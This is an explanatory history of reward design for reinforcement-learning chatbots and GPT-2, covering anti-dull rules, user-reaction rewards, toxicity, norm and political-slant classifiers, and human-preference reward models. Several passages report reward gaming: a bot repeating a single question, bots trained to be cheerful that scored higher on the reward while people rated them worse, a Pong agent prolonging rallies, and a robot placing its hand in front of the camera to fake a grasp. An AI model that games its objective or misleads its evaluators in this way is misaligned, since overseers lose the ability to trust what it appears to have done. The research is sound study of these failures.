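To train a chatbot with reinforcement learning, researchers first had to decide what makes a conversation good and turn that into a score. They can compare a machine translation with a human one, but most remarks in a casual chat have many good replies. Between 2016 and 2020, they tried basing the score on rules they wrote themselves, the reactions of people chatting with the bot, and a classifier of toxic comments.

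### Written rules against dull replies

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) designed the first of these rewards to make chatbots less boring rather than to reduce harm. They started with a recurrent network trained on about 80 million pairs of lines from subtitles. Such networks often answered "I don't know" whatever the user wrote, since this reply is common in the data and fits almost anything. Two copies talking to each other could also get stuck repeating "See you later". The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) calls this work the first attempt to use reinforcement learning in a chatbot that learns the whole path from message to reply.

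The reward was a weighted sum of three scores.

| Score | Weight | A reply scored well if |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of answering | 0.25 | a dull response to it was unlikely |
| Information flow | 0.25 | it differed from the same speaker's previous remark |
| Coherence | 0.50 | it fitted the conversation and made the previous remark easy to guess |

For ease of answering, the researchers wrote down eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea". For each new reply $a$, the program calculated how likely the original network was to respond with one of them:

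$$r_1=-\frac{1}{8}\sum_{s}\frac{1}{N_s}\log p(s\mid a),$$

where $N_s$ is the number of words in the dull response $s$. If the network gives every word of the dull responses a probability of 0.3, the score is about 1.2. If it gives them 0.1, the score rises to about 2.3.

During training, two copies of the model talked to each other from an opening line, and a version of REINFORCE made the replies in high-scoring conversations more likely. The conversations were two turns long at first and later grew to five. Li and colleagues compared the result with an earlier model that already avoided generic replies. Judges who saw single replies preferred the new model in 40% of cases and the old one in 36%. Among judges who read whole simulated conversations, the figures were 72% and 12%.

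Training also exposed a gap in the rules. Two copies of the model sometimes asked each other's name and age in an endless cycle. The information-flow score compared only consecutive remarks by the same speaker, so it did not penalize alternating between two questions. Li and colleagues conceded that hand-written rewards could not cover everything that makes a conversation good, and that the rewards should ideally come from people.

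### Rewards from users' reactions

Three years later, Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took up that idea in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (2019). They built a website where people could chat freely with a bot and then rate it. Earlier studies had mostly shown raters one reply to a fixed piece of dialogue, which hides some failures, such as repetition. One of the bots kept replying "I'm sorry", which could seem sensible to someone who saw it only once.

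Jaques and colleagues put more than 40 bots on the site and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. They then calculated rewards from what users did next. A reply got a higher reward if the user's response was cheerful, long or contained "ha", and if the conversation went on for many turns. They judged the mood with DeepMoji, a network trained on Twitter posts to predict which emoji goes with a text. Two further rewards, which did not depend on the user's reaction, were for staying close in meaning to the user's message and for asking questions (0.5 for a question word such as "what" and 0.5 for a question mark). All the rewards had weights between 0.12 and 0.16.

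Users could also vote individual replies up or down, but few did. Every message, by contrast, contained a reaction without extra effort from the user. Because the log kept the full text, the researchers could think of a new reward months later and train on it without collecting more chats. But people had reacted only to the replies in the log, so a newly generated reply had no score. On the podcast Talk RL, Natasha Jaques later contrasted this with OpenAI's reward models, which can score any number of new replies.

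Jaques also recalled that rewards for the whole conversation, such as its length, had been very difficult to optimize. Jaques's 2025 talk, *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, described reinforcement learning for language models as still largely limited to improving single responses.

### Learning offline as a safety measure

To avoid repeating what happened with Tay, Jaques and colleagues trained each bot offline, on a fixed log, so it talked to nobody until training was over. This let them clean the data and test each bot before release. In a follow-up with a larger log, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Jaques, Shen and colleagues removed profanities, one-character messages and invalid inputs, which reduced 46,061 pairs to 45,179.

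Offline learning has a technical cost. Q-learning estimates the value of a word $a$ in a situation $s$ as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best word that could follow:

$$Q(s,a)=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Taking the maximum tends to select estimates that are too high. Suppose three possible next words are all worth 1, but the network's estimates are 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. The program then values the best option at 1.4. The error grows with the number of options, and these bots chose among 20,000 words. If all 20,000 were equally good and the estimates had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate would be about 0.4 too high. The equation then carries this error into the estimates for earlier words.

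A program that can explore corrects this error by choosing the overrated word, receiving a lower reward than estimated and reducing its estimate. An offline program never receives that reward, so it comes to favour words and phrases that are rare or absent in the log, where its estimates are least reliable.

Jaques and colleagues used two main remedies. They estimated each future value five times, with different random parts of the network switched off, and kept the lowest estimate. The five estimates differ most where data are scarce, so keeping the lowest reduces the least reliable ones most. They also added the KL penalty from *Sequence Tutor*, which discouraged words to which the original model gave a low probability.

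### What people thought of the bots

In the 2019 live test, 90 paid workers chatted with the bots for at least three turns each and gave 718 sets of ratings. They scored quality, fluency, diversity, relevance and empathy from 1 to 7, so a bot's total could range from 5 to 35. In 2020, 80 workers gave 600 sets of ratings after at least six turns.

| Training | Total, 2019 test | Total, 2020 test |
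|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.59 ± 1.76 | 16.03 ± 1.93 |
| Q-learning, no KL penalty | 11.91 ± 1.58 | 8.70 ± 0.97 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 13.98 ± 1.81 | 12.18 ± 1.59 |
| Ψ-learning with KL penalty | 14.67 ± 1.82 | 11.30 ± 1.63 |

(The published total of 11.91 seems to be a misprint, since the five scores behind it add up to 10.92.)

With the KL penalty, the bots wrote plausible English and became polite and constantly cheerful. Without it, the bot put a question in every reply and used all 30 tokens it was allowed, which produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?"

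But people liked the original model better than any of the bots in the table. The 2019 paper compared its methods only with one another and mentioned in a footnote that ratings had not improved over the original model. The original model's score of 18.59 appeared a year later, beside the other 2019 scores, in an appendix to the 2020 paper. Reinforcement learning had lowered the total by about four points in both tests, well outside the margins of error. In 2020 the largest loss was in diversity, where the original model scored 4.05 and the two bots with the penalty scored 2.65 and 2.30. Jaques and colleagues suspected that, because the log was small, the bots had learned a narrow range of replies that had earned high rewards.

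The training did increase what the reward measured. In 2020 the bots trained with the penalty drew more laughter and more positive messages from users than the original model did. Users evidently responded warmly to a cheerful bot but still rated the conversation as worse.

The evidence for learning from reactions rather than votes also weakened between the two tests. In 2019, a bot that learned only from users' mood scored 15.40, and one that learned only from votes scored 13.00. In 2020, with a larger log, the mood bot scored 14.40 and the vote bot 14.53. The best single-reward bot that year was rewarded for avoiding repetition, which doesn't depend on users' reactions, and it scored 15.48, close to the original model's score.

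Jaques and colleagues argued in 2020 that some applications need appropriate, polite language even if some users enjoy it less. That is reasonable, but these experiments couldn't show whether the bots had become more appropriate and polite at the expense of users' enjoyment. The rewards had no term for harmful replies, and the raters didn't score harm. Offline learning made the procedure safer by allowing tests before release, but it didn't by itself make the bots less offensive.

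### A penalty for toxic replies

Several members of the same group addressed offensive replies directly in September 2019. Saleh and colleagues claimed only to be the first to use reinforcement learning for this in open-ended dialogue. Earlier that year, *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019) had described itself as the first proposed solution to malicious chatbot replies. Its method searched for inputs that triggered bad replies and trained the model to make those replies less likely, without a reward score.

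Their recurrent model was first trained on Reddit conversations that Ghandeharioun and colleagues had collected, then on conversations with a copy of itself with fixed weights. Each of these conversations began with a sentence from the training data, and each side added three turns, for seven remarks in all. The researchers kept the conversations short because longer ones tended to go off topic or become incoherent.

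The toxicity score came from a simple classifier that combined naive Bayes and logistic regression. It was trained on 160,000 online comments that people had labelled for toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and hatred of particular groups. The reward was the negative of the probability that the classifier assigned to a reply being toxic, so a reply with a probability of 0.9 received −0.9. The program then rescaled the rewards to a common spread.

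As a separate check, the researchers generated replies to 10,000 remarks from the test data and counted those with swear words. About 150 of the original model's replies (1.5%) contained them. After training against the classifier, fewer than 50 did, a drop far too large to be chance.

The swear-word count didn't use the classifier, so it is better evidence than a falling toxicity score alone. But the two measures overlap, since classifiers of this type usually work from counts of words and short phrases, and swear words are the easiest sign of toxicity for them to learn. Both could miss a politely worded insult, and any bias in the classifier would carry over into the reward. The bot also had little exposure to abuse in training, because its partner was a model that rarely swore. When a user called one of the finished bots an idiot, it gave the harmless but irrelevant reply that it was in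 its sunroom a lot.

### Updating words and updating whole replies

Much of the paper is about which part of the model should learn from the reward. The model had three connected networks, one to process the latest remark, one to track the conversation and one to write the reply. Before writing, the model drew a list of 600 random numbers, $z$, from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depended on the conversation so far. These numbers influenced the whole reply, so they worked as a rough plan for it.

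Saleh and colleagues' method, variational hierarchical reinforcement learning or VHRL, treats drawing the plan as another choice that the reward can reinforce, alongside the choice of words. It minimizes

$$-\big(\alpha R\,\log p(z\mid s)+\beta R\,\log\pi(y\mid z,s)\big),$$

where $s$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the reply, $R$ is the total of present and discounted future rewards, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two updates. The second term is ordinary word-level REINFORCE. The first changes the distribution of plans.

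Suppose the plan were a single number drawn from a distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the model drew 0.8. If the reply earned a reward of +1, a step size of 0.1 would move the mean to 0.08, making plans near 0.8 more likely. A reward of −1 would move it to −0.08. Changing the mean can affect every word of later replies, whereas a word-level update has to adjust many separate choices.

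The extra update made no difference for toxicity, as both methods lowered the classifier's score equally well. Saleh and colleagues thought this was because toxicity depends closely on word choice. VHRL did better at avoiding repetition and staying close to the meaning of the user's remark. Avoiding repetition is hard to learn one word at a time, because whether a reply repeats something from earlier in the conversation depends on the whole reply.

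### One question, asked again and again

One of the paper's five rewards was based on toxicity. The others were for positive mood, similarity to the user's remark, avoiding repetition, and asking questions. A reply earned the question reward if it contained a question word and a question mark.

Plain REINFORCE earned more of the question reward than VHRL did by learning a single question and asking it repeatedly. Its objective had no KL penalty, and the question reward did not favour new questions over repeated ones. Human raters scored ten bots on four scales from 1 to 7, excluding empathy, and gave the REINFORCE bot a total of 9.80, the lowest in the test. Its diversity score was 2.45. The VHRL bot trained with the same reward had the highest total, 14.14.

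The lowest-rated bot also had the longest average chat length, 12.98. Saleh and colleagues used chat length as a sign of engagement, and elsewhere in the paper cited longer chats as a point in favour of VHRL. This result suggests that people may keep typing for other reasons, perhaps because a bot keeps asking them questions.

To address this, they combined the rewards so that a trick that satisfied one would lose points on another. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had also argued that a mixture of conflicting goals is harder to exploit. In the combined reward, avoiding repetition had a weight of 0.5 and asking questions 0.25, so repeating the same question was no longer an easy way to score well. Positive mood had a weight of 0.15, and similarity and low toxicity had 0.05 each.

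With the combined reward, the REINFORCE bot scored 13.84 in total. It no longer clearly failed, though this score came from a separate test. But the combined reward preserved conversation quality partly by giving toxicity very little weight.

### How much the ratings can bear

Saleh and colleagues concluded from their test of the combined reward that REINFORCE made conversations slightly worse than the original model's, and that only VHRL could improve the rewarded traits while also raising people's ratings.

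| | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 2.89 | 4.47 | 3.67 | 2.80 | 13.84 |
| Original model | 2.84 | 4.53 | 4.43 | 2.47 | 14.27 |
| VHRL | 2.91 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 2.67 | 14.49 |

The differences in the totals are tiny. VHRL's lead of 0.22 over the original model is about a twentieth of a point per scale, and REINFORCE's deficit of 0.43 is about a tenth. REINFORCE scored higher than the original model for quality and relevance, and its lower total came mainly from its diversity score.

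The researchers recruited 100 workers but published no margins of error for these scores. We can estimate them roughly from the 2020 test by Jaques and colleagues, which used the same website and similar bots. That test had a margin of ±1.93 with 40 ratings, each a total over five scales, which implies a standard deviation of about 6 for individual totals, or about 5 for totals over four scales. Even if all 100 workers had rated both bots, the margin on the difference between two bots would be about ±1.4, assuming independent ratings. The same workers probably rated several bots, which would narrow the margin somewhat, but hardly enough to make a gap of 0.22 or 0.43 meaningful. With independent ratings, it would take roughly 4,000 ratings per bot to reduce the margin to 0.22.

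Versions of the original model trained on the same Reddit data took part in three of the group's tests. Over the four shared scales, they scored 14.42 in the test by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 14.27 in the one by Saleh and colleagues, and 12.96 in the 2020 test. Here too, a change of raters and a longer minimum chat apparently affected the scores more than either training method did.

Small tests like this were normal at the time. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) looked at 117 comparisons of ratings in 41 papers from a 2019 conference and found that 34% of the experiments didn't report how many ratings each item received. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) warns that typical rating studies, which use a median of 100 generated texts, are too small to detect small differences between models. The ratings can still support the larger claims. For example, the gap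 of 4.34 points between the two question bots is about three times the estimated margin, so people did dislike the repeated question.

The ratings can't show how much the reduction in swearing lowered the quality of conversation. The bots in the table had learned from a reward in which toxicity counted for 5%. The bots that learned only to avoid toxicity scored 11.98 with REINFORCE and 12.82 with VHRL, but they were in the other test, which didn't include the original model. Those totals are lower than the original model's 14.27. Learning to avoid toxicity may have lowered the ratings by a point or two, or the two groups of raters may have used the scales differently.

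## Classifiers of social norms and political slant as the reward for GPT-2

The toxicity classifier that Saleh and colleagues used probably responded mostly to rude words, but a polite sentence can describe theft or cruelty. From 2019, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and the University of Kentucky tried to classify the behaviour that a text describes, and a Georgia Tech group then used such classifications to train GPT-2. In 2021, a group based mainly at Dartmouth College took a related approach to political slant.

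### A classifier trained on a children's comic

Training such a classifier requires many descriptions of behaviour, each labelled as acceptable or not. For *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took these from *Goofus and Gallant*, a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Its two characters face the same everyday situations. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the character's name serves as the label.

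The researchers call behaviour normative if it conforms to what a society expects and non-normative if it doesn't. They took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, leaving out older strips because social conventions had changed. They replaced the characters' names with pronouns so that a classifier couldn't rely on the name Goofus to identify bad behaviour. They used half of the sentences for training and half for testing.

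The best classifier was a version of BERT, a transformer pretrained to fill in missing words. It matched the comic's labels on 90.8% of the test sentences, while twenty people who labelled sentences from the comic matched them 81.8% of the time. BERT's higher score doesn't make it the better judge of behaviour, because it had already trained on nearly 700 sentences from the same strip and could learn its patterns, while the people had only their own sense of right and wrong to go on.

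A reward for GPT-2 has to work on text unrelated to the comic, and the classifier did much worse on such text. Frazier and colleagues tried it on plot ideas from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook for writers, and on summaries of science fiction from fan websites. With no further training, BERT scored 74.1% on *Plotto* and 65.0% on the science fiction. The reported precision and recall imply that about 74% of the *Plotto* sentences were non-normative and about 63% of the science-fiction sentences were normative, so always choosing the more common label in each dataset would have scored almost as well. BERT had still learned something useful, since its answers correlated with people's labels at 0.34 on *Plotto* and 0.38 on the science fiction, where 0 means no relation.

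Extra training on labelled examples from each collection raised BERT's accuracy to 83.8% and 87.4%. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) later reported accuracies of 83% and 85% without such training, but in the 2019 tables only the versions with extra training are that accurate.

### Using the verdict to train GPT-2

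Ziegler and colleagues had trained GPT-2 against a reward model learned from human choices. In January 2020, Peng, Frazier and colleagues replaced the reward model with a classifier of social norms, which gave each continuation from the small version of GPT-2 a binary label, acceptable or not. They scaled the ordinary next-word loss on the continuation according to this label and used it to update the model's weights. They then repeated the process on the same prompts with the updated model.

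The label is binary, so a sentence about pushing into a queue can receive the same penalty as one about a murder. *Stochastic Parrots Looking for Stochastic Parrots* (2023) describes a similar attempt to make GPT-2 follow norms, using a classifier of positive and negative tone as the reward. Adding a third label for neutral text, worth 0.5, helped the training.

Peng and colleagues checked their classifiers against people's judgments of generated text and found them 81–90% accurate. Because the classifiers mislabel at least one text in ten, the better evidence comes from people's labels of text the models generated before and after training.

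| Type of text | Non-normative before | Non-normative after | Sentences needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday stories | 58% | 23% | 15 |
| Plot summaries | 73% | 53% | 45 |
| Science fiction | 27% | 18% | 165 |

The test sets were small, so the last column gives the estimated number of independently labelled sentences per model needed for a difference of that size to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A small test can support the result for everyday stories, but the science-fiction result needs a fairly large one.

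In their abstract, Peng and colleagues report that training reduced non-normative text by 27–61% relative to the starting rate. The 27% reduction, on plot summaries, still left more than half of the sentences non-normative. The largest reduction was on everyday stories, for which they used a classifier that had not been trained on *Goofus and Gallant*. That result is therefore evidence for classifier rewards in general, but not for the comic as a source of norms.

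The researchers also tried classifiers of toxicity and sentiment in the same loop. The share of toxic text fell from 57% to 31% for a GPT-2 first trained on toxic comments, and from 33% to 29% for one first trained on a balanced mix. Distinguishing the second change from chance would take about 1,000 labelled texts per model. The first drop may be partly due to reinforcement learning undoing the earlier toxic training. The balanced mix is the more relevant test for someone who wants to clean up an ordinary model, and the method achieved little in that test.

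### The sign of the penalty

Scaling the loss is an odd way to punish a sentence, because training lowers the loss on a sentence by making its words more likely. Write $\ell(s)$ for the next-word loss on a generated sentence $s$. As printed, the equations of Peng and colleagues give a punished sentence a loss of $(1+\rho\beta)\,\ell(s)$, where the product $\rho\beta$ sets the strength of the punishment. A step of gradient descent on this loss is

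$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha(1+\rho\beta)\nabla_\theta\,\ell(s)=\theta+\alpha(1+\rho\beta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(s),$$

if $\ell(s)$ is the summed loss over the words. (Averaging over the words changes the size of the step but not its direction.) The right-hand side is the REINFORCE update with a reward of $1+\rho\beta$. If $\rho\beta$ is positive, so is the reward, and the update makes the punished sentence more likely. It even does so more strongly than ordinary training on that sentence would.

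The method works when $\rho\beta$ is negative. Below −1, the reward is negative and training directly lowers the punished sentence's probability. Between −1 and 0, training still raises the probability of a punished sentence whenever the model produces one, but by less than for an acceptable sentence. Since probabilities must sum to one, the acceptable sentences gain on average. In the earlier example of a model equally likely to write "legend" or "moron", suppose that "legend" keeps its ordinary loss, a factor of 1.

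| $\rho\beta$ | Factor on the loss for "moron" | Average push on the raw score of "legend" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.125 |
| −2 | −1 | +0.5 |

So the printed formula trains the model towards insults if $\rho\beta$ is positive and away from them if it is negative. The paper links to no code that would show which sign was used, and later work doesn't settle the question. Al Nahian and colleagues report only that the fine-tuning reduced non-normative text. Frazier (2022) writes in a doctoral thesis proposal, *Learning Social Norms from Stories*, that the technique augments the loss function of models such as GPT, but gives no formula. The 2023 work with the sentiment classifier used a different loss, the mean absolute error.

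The most likely explanation is a misprint or a constant that was negative in practice. People found less non-normative text after training on all three kinds of story, but reinforcing non-normative sentences should have produced more of it.

Peng and colleagues ran no control without the labels, so something else could have caused part of the improvement. A model that trains repeatedly on its own continuations of the same prompts can become increasingly confident in a few typical sentences, whatever the labels are. Henderson and colleagues had found that a chatbot's most probable replies were much less offensive than its average ones, so greater confidence alone might reduce bad text. This could plausibly explain the science-fiction result, but it fits the plot summaries less well, because the typical sentence there was already non-normative. Training a second model the same way with shuffled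 labels would have distinguished the two explanations.

### Whose norms the classifier encodes

Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier reflects Western, and specifically American, norms. It also reflects a magazine's idea of how children should behave. When Al Nahian and colleagues used the classifier to guide programs that play text games, they designed one game around a bank robbery, partly because the comic used to train the classifier contains no bank robberies. The player could shoot the robber or persuade him to surrender, and shooting him took fewer steps.

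The two other collections have American labels too. For each sentence, Frazier and colleagues asked five workers in the United States whether the behaviour would be surprising or unsurprising in its context, and used the answers as labels of normativity. But people can be surprised by behaviour they approve of, such as a stranger giving away a fortune, and unsurprised by behaviour they disapprove of, such as a politician breaking a promise.

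The researchers then kept only the sentences on which the five workers, all from one country, largely or wholly agreed. This left 555 of 900 sentences from *Plotto* and 445 of 800 from the science fiction, a loss of 38% and 44%. The researchers had already removed more than 500 plot ideas from *Plotto* because the book contains openly racist and misogynistic ones. The accuracy figures therefore describe the easier cases. GPT-2 also writes sentences that people disagree about, and during training the classifier still has to label each of them 0 or 1.

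Frazier and colleagues suggest retraining the classifier on labelled stories from other cultures, if such stories can be found. Each society could then have its own classifier, but this wouldn't help with disagreement within a society. In a dissertation on aligning AI with diverse values, Sorensen observes that most alignment research treats human preferences as if they were all the same. Using a single classifier with two labels is a clear example.

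The classifier also labels each sentence without its context, although "She took the money" could describe a theft or a payday. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that whether an act is appropriate can depend on what came before it, and cutting GPT-2's continuations at the first comma or full stop removes still more context. Al Nahian and colleagues found that an action's phrasing can strongly affect its label, so they asked 50 workers to describe the actions in their games and kept three descriptions of each. By 2022, Frazier argued that one-off events are not enough to judge a person's behaviour and that social acceptability is not binary.

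The larger problem for storytelling is that the classifier labels the behaviour a text describes rather than the text itself. A novel that condemns a murder has to describe it, and so does a news report about one. A model trained to avoid non-normative sentences would write both poorly, even though neither is harmful.

Peng and colleagues also note that anyone could reverse their penalty and train a model to produce more of the text it was meant to remove. Frazier and colleagues had made the same point about the classifier, where someone need only swap the two labels, and gave the example of a GPT-2 that writes like an internet troll. Ziegler and colleagues' accident with a reversed sign shows how little effort this takes. Despite the warning, *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) released the sentences from the comic, with the magazine's permission.

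### Measuring political slant

In politics, people disagree about which side is right. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration*, instead rewarded text that was hard to place on either side. They used the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 and prompts that mentioned a person's name, an American state or a political topic. Given the prompt "I want to talk about marijuana, because", GPT-2 continued with "I believe it should be legal and not regulated."

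To score the output, the researchers trained a classifier on about 120,000 articles from ten American news outlets, including CNN, *The New York Times*, Fox News and Breitbart. They labeled each article liberal or conservative according to its outlet, so even a Fox News report on a storm counted as conservative. The classifier gave texts that seemed liberal a score near 0 and those that seemed conservative a score near 1. On news articles, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.984 out of 1. Such a high figure calls for caution because the classifier may have learned the outlets' house styles along with their politics, even though the researchers had removed the outlets' names.

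Liu and colleagues defined two kinds of bias. Indirect bias compares the scores for one group of prompts, such as those with men's names, with the scores for all the prompts of that type:

$$B_{\text{indirect}}(o,A)=d\big(\text{scores for } o,\ \text{scores for all of } A\big).$$

Here $o$ is the group, $A$ is the attribute it belongs to (gender, in this case), and $d$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to shift one set of scores to make it match the other. Direct bias uses prompts that already take a side, such as "My friend Amy votes for Hillary because" and the same sentence with Trump. It is the difference between the indirect bias with liberal prompts and with conservative ones:

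$$B_{\text{direct}}=\big|B^{L}_{\text{indirect}}-B^{C}_{\text{indirect}}\big|.$$

Neither indirect bias nor direct bias measures how liberal or conservative the text is. If GPT-2 wrote equally left-wing text about every state, the scores for each group would match the overall scores and the indirect bias would be zero. Liu and colleagues mention that indirect bias doesn't show a direction. Direct bias doesn't either, because it subtracts one such distance from another. The published values also reach 4.27, which is impossible for a plain distance between scores between 0 and 1, so they must be on some other scale and can only be compared with each other.

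### Two rewards for neutral text

Liu and colleagues built one reward from word lists and one from a classifier. For the first, they picked 250 typically liberal and 250 typically conservative words from the news articles. GPT-2 represents each word as a sequence of numbers, called an embedding, so a program can calculate the distance between the model's current state and each listed word. The reward was high when the state was far from both lists, with a penalty for being closer to one than the other.

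For the second reward, they trained another classifier on the same news data, using GPT-2's internal representation of the text. If this classifier gives the more likely side a probability of $p$, the reward for that step is $-\log p$. The reward is 0.69 when both sides are equally likely ($p=0.5$), 0.11 at $p=0.9$, and 0.01 at $p=0.99$. The program combined the rewards for the last few words, giving more weight to the most recent ones.

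Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 as it generated text, rather than retraining it as in the usual training loop. Before the model chose each word, the program made 15 small adjustments to the model's internal state to raise the reward. A KL term kept the adjusted word probabilities near the original ones, and the program halved or doubled the weight of the reward to control the distance, much as Schulman and colleagues had done with their penalty. Steering slowed generation, which took about 1.3 seconds per 100 tokens with the classifier and 0.8 without it.

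The researchers describe this as reinforcement learning, and they borrowed from PPO the ratio between new and old probabilities. But both rewards depend on the model's internal state, which varies smoothly, rather than on sampled words, so a gradient can pass directly from the reward to the model. Other groups used reinforcement learning because sampled words block that gradient. Users could apply the method without GPT-2's training data and without retraining the model from scratch.

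### Less measured bias, higher perplexity

Both rewards reduced both kinds of bias on average across names, states and topics. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also replaced politically loaded words after GPT-2 had written them, once using ordinary near-synonyms and once using embeddings designed to be politically neutral. The last column gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Lower values usually mean more fluent text.

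| Method | Indirect bias | Direct bias | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 1.31 | 1.07 | 28.7 |
| Near-synonyms | 1.30 | 0.90 | 33.8 |
| Neutral embeddings | 1.17 | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| Word-list reward | 0.63 | 0.59 | 63.7 |
| Classifier reward | 0.34 | 0.29 | 62.5 |

Indirect bias on immigration, the most contentious topic, fell from 4.27 to 0.33 with the classifier reward. The word lists were less dependable, increasing indirect bias from 0.70 to 0.93 on electoral questions and from 0.84 to 1.16 on social issues such as abortion. However, the test somewhat favored the classifier reward, because Liu and colleagues trained the separate steering and scoring networks on the same articles with the same labels. Any confusion between politics and house style would therefore appear in both.

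Perplexity more than doubled at the strongest setting. The researchers say that it doesn't grow drastically even then, which is true only in comparison with the weakest setting. For prompts with names, perplexity rose from 27.9 with no steering to 53.4 at a strength of 0.1, while indirect bias fell by just 0.06. Increasing the strength to 0.9 raised perplexity only to 56.7 and reduced indirect bias by 0.29. Since most of the increase in perplexity came at the weakest setting, there was little reason to use that setting.

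Readers didn't find the steered text worse. Liu and colleagues had 170 online workers rate paragraphs from 1 to 7 without knowing which method had produced them. Readability was 4.33 for GPT-2 alone and 4.93 with the classifier reward, and the small differences in how well the text fitted the prompt could have been chance. The perplexity figures may exaggerate the damage because they came from language models trained on GPT-2's unsteered output. Such models assign higher perplexity to any change of subject or style, even when the text is fluent.

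The same workers saw a much smaller change in bias than the classifier measured. On a scale where 7 means extremely biased, they rated GPT-2 alone at 4.72, the classifier reward at 4.25 and the word-list reward at 4.15. Bias fell by about three quarters on the automatic measures but by only about half a point in the workers' ratings. The workers also rated the word-list reward as slightly less biased, although it had done worse on the automatic measures. Some of the gap may be due to prompts such as "My friend votes for Trump because", which leave little room for a neutral answer. More recently, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to the political consistency of current models.

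## Learning the reward from human comparisons

Classifier rewards depended on labels that people had made for other purposes, such as the morals of a children's comic or the politics of news outlets. Those labels didn't cover GPT-2's output, so the classifiers could fail on it. Each new goal also needed its own labelled writing, and a team that wanted more vivid prose would have had trouble finding a classifier for it.

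People can easily judge vividness, including in the model's own text, but judging every text would take too long. If a training run needs two million continuations and a person spends ten seconds on each, the judging takes more than 5,500 hours. With a reward model, people judge only a few thousand texts. The reward model is a network that learns to predict their judgments and then scores the rest.

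### Pairs of video clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed this method on simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to train programs for goals that people can recognize but can't easily demonstrate or write as a formula, such as making a one-legged robot do a backflip.

The program showed a person two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the person chose the better one. A network gave every moment in a clip a score. If the scores in the two clips add up to $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

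$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, which works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. A clip that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of three points raises that to 95%. Training adjusted the scores to make the person's choices more probable. The researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning trained the program to earn higher predicted scores, and the person compared clips of its new behaviour.

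The researchers tested the method on tasks with a known score, which they hid from the program. With 700 human comparisons, the program nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight robot tasks. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the program improved on most of them but never got past the first level of *Qbert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game *Enduro*, it did better than a program trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

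The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), staff also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip.

Two failures from these experiments came up again with language models. When the researchers collected every comparison at the start of training, the program that played *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on endlessly. The reward model was trained only on comparisons of early play and learned only part of the goal. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't have fixed this, because the people judging the clips were mistaken. OpenAI added thick lines to the picture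 to help them judge depth.

### From clips to text

In September 2019, a team that included three of the same researchers applied the method to the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. Ziegler and colleagues argued that this work mattered for safety because people express complicated values in language, and because some proposals for supervising advanced AI, such as having two systems debate in front of a human judge, need machines that can talk with people. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) adds that a learned reward can represent criteria such as "don't lie" during training. On capability, the researchers argued that imitation can't correct the mistakes a model makes in its own text, and that rewarding a formula such as ROUGE can make the text worse.

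Ziegler and colleagues took the KL penalty from Jaques and colleagues. Jaques's group had mostly inferred what users liked from their reactions, whereas Ziegler's group asked people to choose between the model's outputs.

For each prompt, GPT-2 wrote four continuations, and a worker hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI picked the best. Reading the prompt takes time, and a choice among four gives three comparisons per reading instead of one. Later researchers mostly went back to pairs, as Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) note in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. An earlier version had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their standards drifted as the model's output changed.

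The reward model started as a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that produced a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a continuation $y$. If the person picked continuation $b$, the loss was

$$-\log\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{e^{r(x,y_0)}+e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}+e^{r(x,y_3)}}.$$

The fraction is a softmax, which turns any list of scores into probabilities that sum to one. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, and minimizing that version would make the person's choices less probable.)

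Suppose a person is asked to pick the happiest of four continuations of "The constable looked up" and picks the second. The untrained reward model gives them the scores below.

| Continuation | Score | Predicted chance of being picked | Score after one step | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
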